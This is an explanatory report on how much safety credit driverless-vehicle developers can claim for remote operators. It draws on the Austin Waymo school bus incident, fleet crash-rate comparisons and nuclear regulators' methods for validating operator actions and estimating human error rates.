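# What field evidence would show that remote human intervention works as claimed

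## What crediting a remote operator means

Driverless vehicles and other mobile robots sometimes meet situations their software cannot handle, such as a line of cones across the only open lane. Nobody on board can take control, so developers employ remote operators, who advise or control the machine from elsewhere over a communication link, usually a mobile network. A takeover is any response by a remote operator to a machine's difficulty, whether the operator gives advice or takes control.

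A remote operator can get a stuck taxi moving again, which saves the company money and spares the passenger a wait. An operator may also prevent an injury. A developer credits the operator when it relies on that protection to argue that the vehicle is safe. The developer then assumes that human help will arrive and work in some share of the cases that call for it. The size of that share can change a fleet's estimated risk a hundredfold, so it matters a great deal where the number comes from.

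### Stopping, advising and driving

A vehicle that cannot continue should come to rest in a minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's driverless-vehicle rules, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A truck stopped clear of the freeway with its hazard lights on would be a typical example. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes something similar in answering questions from US senator Edward Markey: if one of Aurora's driverless trucks requests help and no one replies, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, "such as pulling safely off the freeway".

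Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that simply stopping does not always reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions about braking and reaction times, they judged this maneuver unsafe.

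In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice, and the on-board system decides how to act on it. Wempe (2026), in Motional's reply to Senator Markey, gives the example of a robotaxi in a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The car stops and sends the operator a proposed plan. The operator approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked stretch, and the car makes the manoeuvre only if its own sensors show the way is clear.

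In remote driving, the operator directly controls the machine's motion. In Tesla's reply to the senator, Steakley (2026) says the company allows this as a last resort. An operator can take control of a robotaxi that is stationary or barely rolling and drive it at up to 10 mph, to get it out of an awkward spot without waiting for someone to fetch it. A remote driver also has authority to overrule the on-board system, according to FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving. California law requires remote drivers to have a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

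### The safety case and the credited rate

A safety case is a structured argument, resting on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a company that wants to run robotaxis at night in one city might make the top-level claim that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Narrower claims support that one, each with its own evidence. Track tests show that the cars detect pedestrians in the dark, and supplier data show how rarely the brakes fail. The company may also claim that a remote operator will resolve whatever the cars cannot, and that claim needs evidence as much as the claim about the brakes does.

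Regulators increasingly require such arguments. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that manufacturers must prepare a structured safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first UN regulation for fully driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June, takes the same approach. For remote operations, California requires the description of the safety case to include what triggers a request for help, how fast people respond, the average and maximum delay on the link, and the training that operators receive. These requirements do not include the share of cases in which the operator responded correctly.

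The missing number is the credited intervention rate, the share of demands that a safety case assumes the remote operator will resolve correctly and in time. A demand is a situation in which avoiding harm requires human help, whether or not the machine requests it. This is much narrower than "a call to the operator". McNamara (2026), in Waymo's reply to the senator, says that Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their own requests before an agent answers, so those requests are not demands.

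With a demand rate and a success rate in hand, the arithmetic takes one line:

residual rate = demand rate × (1 − success rate)

The residual rate is how often a demand goes unresolved. Suppose a fleet meets 100 demands per million operating hours and its safety case credits the operators with a success rate of 0.99. The residual rate is then one per million hours. The table shows the residual rate for different credited success rates at the same demand rate.

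| Credited success rate | Unresolved demands per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0 (no operator) | 100 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 |

A credit of 0.99 therefore has the same effect on the estimate as software that encountered demands a hundred times less often. The table also shows that the result is sensitive to small changes in the credit when the credit is close to 1. Lowering the credit by one percentage point, from 0.99 to 0.98, doubles the residual.

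A large fleet accumulates a million hours of driving quickly. Waymo's cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week in February 2026, according to McNamara. Assuming an average of 20 mph, which is a guess, that is about 200,000 hours a week. At the invented demand rate above, a fleet of that size would face 20 demands a week, and with a success rate of 0.99, one would go unresolved about every five weeks.

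The formula uses a single average for demands that may differ a great deal. Suppose nine in ten demands are easy and operators resolve 99.9% of them, while the tenth is hard and they resolve 90%. The average is about 98.9%, but more than nine-tenths of the failures come from the hard cases. If the company then expands to a city where hard cases make up a fifth of demands, its residual rate nearly doubles even though the operators perform just as well on each kind of demand. Because a success rate depends on the mix of demands, a safety case that applies it to a new mix needs to justify doing so. The formula also doesn't account for severity, since a scraped door and a death each count as one unresolved demand.

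### Four steps to a timely success

Timely success means a correct intervention that takes effect before the time available runs out. It is convenient to speak of the operator's success rate, but the operator supplies only part of it. Four things have to go right:

1. The machine recognises that it needs help.
2. An operator connects.
3. The operator judges the situation correctly and in time.
4. The machine carries out the operator's input.

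A failure at the first step can leave no trace in the operators' logs. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting 11 November 2026, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones. In one incident, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, without injuries or collisions according to Waymo. If a car in such a place mistook the closed lanes for open road, it would send no request. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests and do not watch the cars for signs of trouble, so nobody would step in, however skilled the operators were. This would be a missed demand, meaning a demand for which the machine sent no request for help.

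Connecting takes a working link and a free operator with the right training. The operator then has to judge the situation in the time left, which varies enormously. McNamara puts the average wait between a Waymo car's request and the agent's answer at "a matter of seconds". A car doing 30 mph covers about 67 metres in five seconds, so advice that takes that long comes too late for a hazard just ahead. The same delay makes little difference to a car that has stopped in a quiet street.

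The last step can fail even after good advice, because the link may drop halfway through a manoeuvre or the on-board system may refuse the suggestion. Refusal is often right. For example, McNamara describes a Waymo car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. But wrongly refusing good advice leaves the car stuck, and even when the car is right to refuse bad advice, it still needs better advice before time runs out.

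If each of the four steps works 98% of the time, the whole chain works about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). In the earlier example, that leaves nearly eight unresolved demands per million hours, compared with one at a credit of 0.99. A credit of 0.99 would require each of four equally reliable steps to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

Each later probability in this product is conditional on the earlier steps. Write A, B, C and D for success at the four steps in order, and read the vertical bar as "given":

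P(success) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C), or in symbols P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

The second factor is the chance of connecting once the machine has recognised a demand. The third is the chance of a correct and timely judgement once an operator has connected, and so on. With the factors defined this way, the multiplication is exact even if the steps are not independent.

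The factors in the chain probably aren't independent. A network may work for 99% of all hours and still do badly in a storm, when flooded streets produce a burst of demands and every operator is busy. The chain should therefore use the connection rate during demands, which the network's yearly average can overstate. Similarly, a company that reviews its answered calls and finds 99% of the judgements correct and prompt has estimated only the third factor. If its cars recognise only 90% of the demands they meet, the chain cannot do better than about 89%, however good the operators are.

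### Service help and safety credit

Much of what remote operators do needs no credit. When a vehicle has stopped safely and the operator helps it resume the trip, the benefit is to the service, and without that help the passenger would be late. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes remote assistants as saving a fleet the cost and delay of sending someone out to a vehicle that cannot proceed on its own. Under AVSC (2023), the best-practice document of an industry safety consortium, a vehicle that exceeds its design limits likewise comes to a minimal risk condition and can request remote guidance.

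Remote operators can also be used to prevent harm. A car stopped in or partly in a travel lane on a fast road is a hazard, and every minute without help adds to the danger. Waymo has a tool for this situation that lets a specially trained operator prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph until it is fully on the shoulder. According to McNamara, Waymo had never used it outside training as of February 2026.

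Operators can also limit harm after an accident, when the outcome may still depend on the next decision. They may call an ambulance, talk to the passengers, or tell the on-board system to keep the car still because someone is lying under it.

Remote help needs safety credit only if it prevents or limits harm. The test is whether anyone would be more likely to get hurt without the operator. Job titles are a poor guide to this. BSI (2023), the British standards body's vocabulary, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance and classes monitoring with a view to such interventions as remote driving. California's definition of a remote assistant, however, includes a person who alerts the on-board system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Somebody's safety may depend on that alert, even though the person giving it only advises and does not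 drive.

Where the vehicle stops also matters. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines incidents in which driverless vehicles got into difficulty. In many of them, police or fire crews had to get remote help or disable the self-driving functions by hand. A stopped car can be safe for its passengers and still delay a fire engine, which a developer would miss by classifying every stopped car as a service problem.

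Service help can create a need for safety credit. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that halts at a construction site, calls an operator and drives through under remote guidance. While the car was halted, the operator's absence would only have delayed it. Halfway through, the car is somewhere its software was not built to drive, and if the connection fails there, the software and the operator may both be unable to stop it safely among the workers. Brettin and colleagues propose permitting such guidance only where the vehicle can make a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own, using a system built solely for that purpose. This would shift much of the burden from the operator to the vehicle, and the safety case would have to show that the dedicated system works.

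Where a safety case does claim credit for a remote operator, four kinds of evidence might support the rate it claims: records of real takeovers, unannounced drills (staged demands that the operator cannot tell from real ones beforehand), reviews of near misses, and trends in operator error. Some argue that this evidence is unnecessary because the on-board system keeps the vehicle safe whether or not a human answers. Others argue that a safety case should credit a remote operator only with measured performance.

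## The case that intervention figures are not needed

Some developers would say they don't need to prove how often their remote operators succeed, because their safety cases don't rely on those operators. In early 2026 seven companies answered Senator Markey's questions about their remote operators, and five of them (Waymo, Aurora, Zoox, Motional and Tesla) said their vehicles can drive safely without human help.

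### A vehicle that can do without an answer

The on-board system drives the whole time. A Waymo car that has sent a question keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a reply, according to McNamara, and Waymo does not intend these requests to help the car avoid a collision as it develops.

If a request for remote help gets no reply, the vehicle should stop somewhere safe. Interiano writes that under Aurora's requirements, a request that goes unanswered for any reason "should not" affect the truck's safety. Nalevanko (2026), in Zoox's reply to the senator, says that Zoox's robotaxis can pull over and reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. Wempe describes Motional's remote help as support for the car, not "a failsafe", and reports that this help has not contributed to any crash or near miss at Motional.

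Bad advice from a remote operator should do no harm either. Nalevanko writes that even if an operator is looking at stale video, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". According to McNamara, Waymo designs its system to refuse unsafe paths and checks this in every software release.

If a vehicle can always stop safely by itself, its demand rate is close to zero. By the earlier formula, the residual rate is then also close to zero, whether operators succeed 99% of the time or 9%, so intervention figures would not be needed.

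Waymo applies similar reasoning to its request counts. McNamara calls the raw number "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS" (automated driving system). Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and some requests only ask an agent to check whether the cabin is clean. Motional's experience also suggests that requests depend on the state of the software. Wempe writes that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share has since dropped to about 6% because the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding things.

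Waymo is right that the raw count of requests does not measure danger. A car that sends a thousand questions about litter is no more dangerous than one that sends none. A more useful count would include only the requests where a missing or wrong answer could have hurt someone, and the letters do not give that number.

Tesla's letter fits the argument less well. Steakley says the on-board system can drive safely without remote assistance, but she also writes that remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". Tesla uses remote driving as a last resort, to move cars out of what she calls "a compromising position". If a car in that position endangers anyone, Tesla is relying on the operator for safety. Even Waymo, on its safety data page, calls remote assistance "part of the reason" it has been able to expand safely. That may only mean that remote help keeps a large fleet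 running smoothly, but it seems to conflict with the claim that safety does not depend on remote help.

The argument also depends on a safe stop being available. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff report on the letters, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, points out that the companies assume a vehicle can get off the road without the operator's guidance. Aurora's "should not" is a requirement for the truck, and the letter does not include test results showing how often the truck meets it.

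### The Austin school bus

The developers' argument deals better with missing answers than with wrong ones. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows why. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

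At about 7:55 that morning a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a message to remote assistance asking "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and no crash occurred.

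Everything went as the developers describe until the human's answer arrived. The car was unsure, so it stopped and requested help. If nobody had replied, it might have waited until the bus moved off, which would have been right. Instead, a human answered, and the car then broke the law next to boarding children.

The formula has no place for this. With a success rate of zero, the operator is merely useless, but a real operator can also create a hazard where there was none. A safety case therefore needs a second term:

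added hazard rate = answers per million hours × share dangerously wrong × share of those that the vehicle acts on

Suppose a fleet receives one answer per 100 hours, or 10,000 per million hours. If one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, operators give ten such answers per million hours. If the vehicles reject nine of those, one gets through, which equals the entire residual rate in the earlier example of a fleet with a credit of 0.99. A developer that takes no credit for its operators still faces this hazard, and has to make wrong answers rare or have the vehicle catch them.

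The NTSB has not explained why the Waymo car accepted the answer, but the kind of advice probably mattered. When an operator suggests a path, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect and wait if a cyclist is about to cross. In Austin, the question was what the bus's signals meant. A car that requests help because it cannot tell whether the signals are active has little basis for overruling the reply.

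Human approval can also widen the range of actions a vehicle may take. DuPuis (2026), in May Mobility's reply to the senator, writes that the company's operators can approve choices outside a vehicle's "pre-approved driving behavior", although the on-board system must still validate them. How useful that check is depends on what the system can verify on its own.

Waymo's cars still have some protection after a remote worker gives a wrong answer. In its recall report on earlier school bus incidents, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. If a child had stepped out on East Oltorf Street, the car might well have braked. But the law makes drivers wait so that a child's safety does not depend on last-second braking.

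Senator Markey's staff concluded that the event "casts doubt" on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The event disproves any claim that a vehicle always rejects such advice, but it cannot show how often bad advice gets through, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many such questions its agents answer. A single known case is compatible with one wrong answer in 50 or one in 50,000. The preliminary report also leaves out what the agent could see. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, but the NTSB described an agent's part in only one of them, on 12 January.

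In its response, published in School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), Waymo said it appreciated the NTSB's work and would remain "a committed and collaborative party to the investigation", but did not explain the agent's answer. The article adds that Waymo was working with the district on tests of how its cars respond to the buses' lights. The headline overstates the NTSB's findings, since the agency had not yet determined a probable cause.

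In January, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision and that he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, disagrees. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he estimates that the cars commit school bus violations at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

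The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to the same investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Most of the public argument about Waymo and school buses concerns software. Waymo's recall in December 2025 dealt with cars that had stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be in its way and moved off again. Remote agents played no part in that explanation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents it had identified came afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came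 After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that its cars had improved and had received no citations since March. The defect undermines the claim that a car can safely wait for a remote agent's answer, because the car may leave a safe stop by itself.

### Crash rates as a substitute

A related argument is that whatever remote operators contribute should appear in the fleet's crash record. The record gets worse if a wrong answer causes a collision and better if good advice prevents one. A fleet with very few crashes has therefore shown that its people and software are safe together, and a separate figure for the people would add little.

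Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, make a closely related case in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. They argue that an airbag works in particular kinds of crash, so researchers can judge it on those, but an automated driving system handles all of the driving, so judging it requires comparing crash rates across all of it. They regard performance on the road as the gold standard.

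Waymo has the strongest record to support this case. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to an analysis the company announced in September. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death and 82% fewer that caused any injury. The published figures imply about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

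Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage estimates from the areas where it operates, limited to passenger vehicles on the same types of road and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which can change the human crash rate substantially. Scanlon and colleagues cite research on one San Francisco fleet that shifted its driving to denser districts when it launched commercially. The estimated human crash rate in those districts was over 30% above the county average.

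Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. It makes no such correction for serious crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers. It does not adjust for time of day, and its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

These results set an upper limit on the past harm caused by failures of remote help. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about 0.2 per million hours, assuming an average speed of 20 mph. These failures cannot have caused serious crashes in the comparison at a higher rate than that. But few other developers could make the same argument. As of December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues knew of only one company that had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

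The comparison leaves out some harm and danger. It omits the Austin event because nobody crashed, and it would also omit a robotaxi delaying an ambulance. Waymo counts a crash in which another driver hits its stopped car, but not one in which two drivers hit each other while swerving around it, because it includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo vehicle. This rule is reasonable, since police data do not list untouched vehicles as part of a crash, but it excludes one of the ways a badly stopped car can hurt people.

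Past crash rates also describe past software. Koopman argued that if the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, then the earlier safe miles came from different software and had failed to predict them. Waymo's recall report supports this for the defect it covers, which first appeared with a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is "safe enough" before deployment, and uses crash data only afterwards, as a check.

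### Two fleets with the same record

Even a perfect count of harm would not show how much a fleet depends on its operators. Suppose Fleet A needs an operator's help once every 1,000 hours, and its operators resolve 99.9% of these cases. Fleet B has better software and needs help only once every 100,000 hours, but its operators resolve only 90% of cases. Both fleets have one failure per million hours. If the success rate then fell by one percentage point in each fleet, perhaps because the companies assigned more vehicles to each operator, Fleet A would have 11 failures per million hours and Fleet B would have 1.1.

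| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per million hours | 1,000 | 10 |
| Success rate before | 99.9% | 90% |
| Failures per million hours before | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate after | 98.9% | 89% |
| Failures per million hours after | 11 | 1.1 |

Fleet A's failures rise elevenfold and fleet B's rise by a tenth. If failures are equally harmful in both fleets, their operators contribute the same number of crashes to the record before this rise, and a regulator looking only at that record would have no reason to question fleet A more closely about staffing. A regulator who also had the demand rate and the success rate would easily see the difference between the fleets.

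The change may also be slow to show up in a crash rate. Suppose fleet A had a record like Waymo's, with about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles, and that one failed demand in ten injures someone. At 20 mph, failed demands would account for one or two of those crashes before the drop and about 15 after it. The total would rise by about 14 over the same distance. That rise could easily be due to chance, because a count of 180 typically varies by about 13, its square root. At Waymo's February pace of 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need more than a year to drive that far. The problem would show sooner if failed demands usually caused serious injuries, because those are so rare in the record.

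Fleets may also move from A towards B as their software improves. McNamara says Waymo's requests per mile have fallen materially over time, and Motional's operators now deal with a very different mix of problems than in 2022. If the software learns the easy cases first, operators are left with the hard ones, and their success rate may fall even as the fleet gets safer. A low success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a fleet is unsafe, nor is a high one much reassurance if demands are frequent.

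### When the argument holds

A developer does not need a credited intervention rate if its safety case still holds everywhere the fleet drives with the operator's success rate set to zero. Such a safety case cannot rely on an operator to move a car out of a live traffic lane, or to guide it through roadworks where the car could not stop safely by itself.

It also has to show that the vehicle can stop safely without help. Testers could cut the connection at awkward moments, such as halfway through a guided manoeuvre, and record how often the vehicle stops where it endangers nobody and stays there. They could also leave requests unanswered while the link still works, to test when the vehicle stops waiting for a reply.

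Showing that a vehicle rejects bad advice requires a separate demonstration in which it receives deliberately wrong answers. Some should suggest a path blocked by an obstacle, which the sensors ought to detect. Others should resemble the "No" in Austin, which answered a question the car could not resolve itself. As McNamara describes it, Waymo's check in each software release concerns unsafe path suggestions. A vehicle could pass that check every time and still accept a wrong answer about a school bus.

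The vehicle does not have to catch every wrong answer. In the earlier example, with ten dangerously wrong answers per million hours, rejecting 99% of them would leave one per ten million hours. But the rate of ten was calculated from the number of answers and the share that were wrong. A developer therefore needs both figures, which requires measuring its operators, unless it can show that its vehicles reject practically all dangerous advice.

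## The case for crediting only measured performance

On the opposing view, a safety case should credit remote operators only with a success rate measured in conditions like those they will face at work. If nobody has measured it, the credit should be zero. The main support for this view comes from an argument about safety drivers in test cars and from how nuclear regulators treat plant operators.

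### Safety drivers in test cars

When a company tests self-driving software on public roads, a safety driver usually sits at the wheel, ready to take over. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out what a company should show before it relies on that person. A credible safety case would support three claims:

- The supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time.
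- The supervisor handles failures adequately.
- The software fails in a pattern that people can supervise effectively.

The claim about the failure pattern is the least obvious. Koopman and Osyk multiply the rate at which the software fails by the share of failures that the supervisor does not resolve, which is how the residual rate is calculated. They argue that people find it harder to keep a test safe as the software matures, so that share can rise and better software does not always make testing safer. A driver whose car drifts towards the kerb every ten minutes keeps both hands near the wheel, but after three weeks of flawless driving the same person may stop paying attention.

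The figures below are invented, but they show how this could work.

| Time between software failures | Share the supervisor misses | Unresolved failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 100 |
| 100 hours | 2% | 200 |
| 10,000 hours | 50% | 50 |

Between the first row and the second, the software gets ten times better, but testing becomes twice as dangerous. A company that measured its drivers' success rate at the start and kept using it would expect 10 unresolved failures per million hours at the second stage, when the true figure is 200. The company therefore has to measure the rate again when the software changes.

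### What carries over to remote operators

Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes supervisors from deciders. A supervisor watches the machine and has to step in even if it doesn't request help. A decider answers when the machine sends a question. The 2019 argument applies fully to a remote operator who watches a car continuously with a finger on a stop button, and the delay on the link makes that job even harder.

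Most of the remote assistants in the companies' letters are deciders. A request alerts them to trouble, so they don't have to spot it in hours of uneventful video. But they have to be ready when a request arrives, and Koopman expects on-call staff to stay alert enough to react within a set time.

The need to handle failures adequately remains the same. Koopman reports in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that in January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car, though nobody reported an injury.

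The claim about the failure pattern changes more. If the machine does not recognise a dangerous failure, it sends the operator no request, and the demand is missed. An operator who answers requests all day is unlikely to be idle, but if only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the operator may come to assume that the routine answer is right. Data on safety drivers cannot settle whether this happens, because their job is so different.

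In the talk *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) said that remote help needs a machine that detects the problem and a skilled person who is free to answer, has time to understand the scene, and has the authority to act on it. A test that began with the operator already looking at the right camera would leave out some of the hardest part of the job.

Koopman also rejects the claim that remote assistants have no safety role. He argues that there was no point in requesting an answer if a different one would not have changed what the vehicle did. This argument is persuasive for the question about the Austin school bus, but weaker for the many requests that Waymo's cars resolve before anyone replies, because the answer then makes no difference.

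He wants states to require training records, periodic skill evaluations for remote operators, and logs that identify who handled each interaction. These would provide much of the data needed to calculate a success rate, but he does not recommend a minimum rate.

### Operators in place of automatic protection

Nuclear regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Item B-17* covers how much time operators need for a safety action and when a plant should automate the action instead, an issue the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified in 1978. Chemical plants face a similar question when they credit an operator's response to an alarm.

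By the 1990s some nuclear plants were relying on operators for tasks that the original designs had automated, or giving them less time than before. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that companies often made these changes without adequately considering human performance.

One of its examples is Salem Unit 2. After a pipe break, the plant's emergency cooling draws water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs low, operators have to switch the system to recirculated water, which takes more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the company made a procedure change that shortened the time allowed, and assumed operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small break. The NRC found that the company lacked adequate empirical evidence for the shorter time in the most demanding case, when a particular valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure,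 and the crew trials left out the extra steps it would require.

The company had tested its crews on an easier task than the one it wanted credit for. A robotaxi developer could make the same mistake by timing how long its operators take to deal with double-parked vans and applying the result to freeway closures.

At another plant, Prairie Island, the company planned to have operators shut off nonessential cooling loads after an earthquake. The NRC took enforcement action, objecting that an operator who did the wrong thing or left something out could cause a kind of accident the plant's safety analysis had not covered. The added hazard rate reflects the same concern.

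NRC reviewers typically consider nine points when deciding whether a nuclear plant can take credit for an operator's action. These include the training and written procedures, how the operator will know that the action is needed and that it has worked, and how long the operator would need to recover from a credible mistake. The agency draws on an industry standard that allows an operator to perform a safety action only if a single wrong manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design requirements. Waymo's arrangement in Austin would probably not have met an equivalent standard, because one wrong "No" from a remote worker was enough to send the car past the bus.

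### Available time and required time

The NRC's 2007 guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* explains how to test such a claim in the case of fires. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the NRC then required plants to separate such cables with barriers or distance. Some plants relied instead on workers who would go to the equipment during a fire and operate it by hand. The guide helps NRC reviewers decide whether to accept that substitution.

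An action can be feasible without being reliable. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A video of a remote operator freeing a stuck robotaxi shows only that the intervention is feasible.

The central test compares the time available with the time required. The available time runs from the first sign that someone needs to act until harm occurs if nobody does. The required time is how long people take to notice the sign, work out what it means, travel to the equipment, operate it and check the result. The plant calculates the available time, allowing for fires that spread quickly or start in a bad place. It then times a crew in a realistic demonstration and adds an allowance for whatever the demonstration could not reproduce, such as smoke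 or a failing radio.

The NRC convened a panel of experts in 2004 to decide how large the allowance should be. In one exercise, workers had to realign a cooling system and reopen three valves that a fire had closed. The panel assumed that a demonstration had taken 32 minutes and thought a real fire could add between 11 and 27 minutes. It concluded that allowing at least twice the demonstrated time would give "high confidence of a low probability of failure". The guide offers this factor of two as an illustration and does not require it in every case.

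The same comparison works for a robotaxi stuck on a level crossing with a train due in 90 seconds. Suppose that in a test the car takes 10 seconds to recognise that it is stuck, the operator takes 10 to connect and 15 to understand the scene and answer, and the car takes 10 more to clear the tracks. The required time is 45 seconds, so the margin is a factor of two. A developer that timed only the operator's answer would record 15 seconds and conclude that its margin was a factor of six.

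The guide also requires at least one established crew, chosen at random, to demonstrate the action with the plant's minimum staffing and normal procedures. Workers who would wear breathing masks in a fire should wear them in the test. The panel added that a plant should not pick its most recently trained crew and let it prepare. Complex actions need repeat demonstrations, and a worker assigned to the action cannot also be fighting the fire. A remote operations centre following these rules would test on a thinly staffed night shift, over an ordinary mobile connection, and would not count an operator who was already busy with another car.

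If a plant's crew fails the demonstration, the plant has to change the action and try again, or rely on physical protection such as fire barriers.

This precedent supports measurement, but it is less purely empirical than its admirers might wish. The factor of two came from expert judgement, and one successful crew cannot establish a success rate of 99%. A time margin also has no fixed success rate attached to it. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives a formula that connects the two:

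P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ(ln(T / T½) / σ)

Here T is the time available for deciding what to do, excluding the time needed to do it. T½ is the median response time, σ measures how widely response times vary on a logarithmic scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose remote operators take a median of 10 seconds to decide and have 20 seconds available. If σ is 0.3, about 1% of responses come too late, which limits the credit to 0.99 before counting wrong answers. If σ is 0.5, about 8% come too late, and the limit is 0.92 on the same basis. A developer would have to time many responses to find out which limit applies.

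### Error rates from simulators

Nuclear analysts also estimate human error probabilities, meaning the share of attempts at a task that fail, but they have long been short of data. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) describes an early NRC project in which specialists reconstructed real incidents from official reports. Each reconstruction took about a month, and the project had covered only about 20 incidents when it ended in 2011. The results showed in detail how operators behave, but they could not be used to calculate error rates because the reports did not record how often people had succeeded and failed in the same conditions. The Austin school bus incident is hard to interpret for the same reason.

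The NRC then turned to training simulators, where crews rehearse emergencies in a replica of their control room. Its SACADA system divides each exercise into small tasks, such as noticing that a pump has failed. Before a crew attempts a task, instructors record its conditions, including workload and time pressure. The plant's staff enter the result afterwards. By 2018 the database had about 25,000 data points, each recording one crew's performance of one task. The NRC has since published part of it.

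In South Korea's HuREX system, by contrast, specialists identify errors by reviewing videos and logs of simulator sessions. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021) report in *SACADA and HuREX part 2* that HuREX data from one reactor design fill a table of 45,000 rows.

An analyst estimates an error probability by dividing failures by attempts on similar tasks. If a response depends on several critical tasks, the analyst multiplies their success rates, as in the four-step chain, and subtracts the product from 1 to get the chance of failure.

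Traditional handbook values for the probability of skipping a step in a written procedure range from about one in 1,000 to one in 100. Kim and colleagues list 14 tasks for a crew dealing with a burst steam generator tube and a stuck valve. If all 14 were critical and each had a probability of error in that range, the response would fail between 1.4% and 13% of the time.

SACADA describes the conditions of a task in such detail that the number of possible combinations ranges from 60,000 for one type of task to 3 million for another, so even 25,000 data points can't cover them all. Analysts therefore have to pool results from similar conditions, and deciding what counts as similar often takes judgement.

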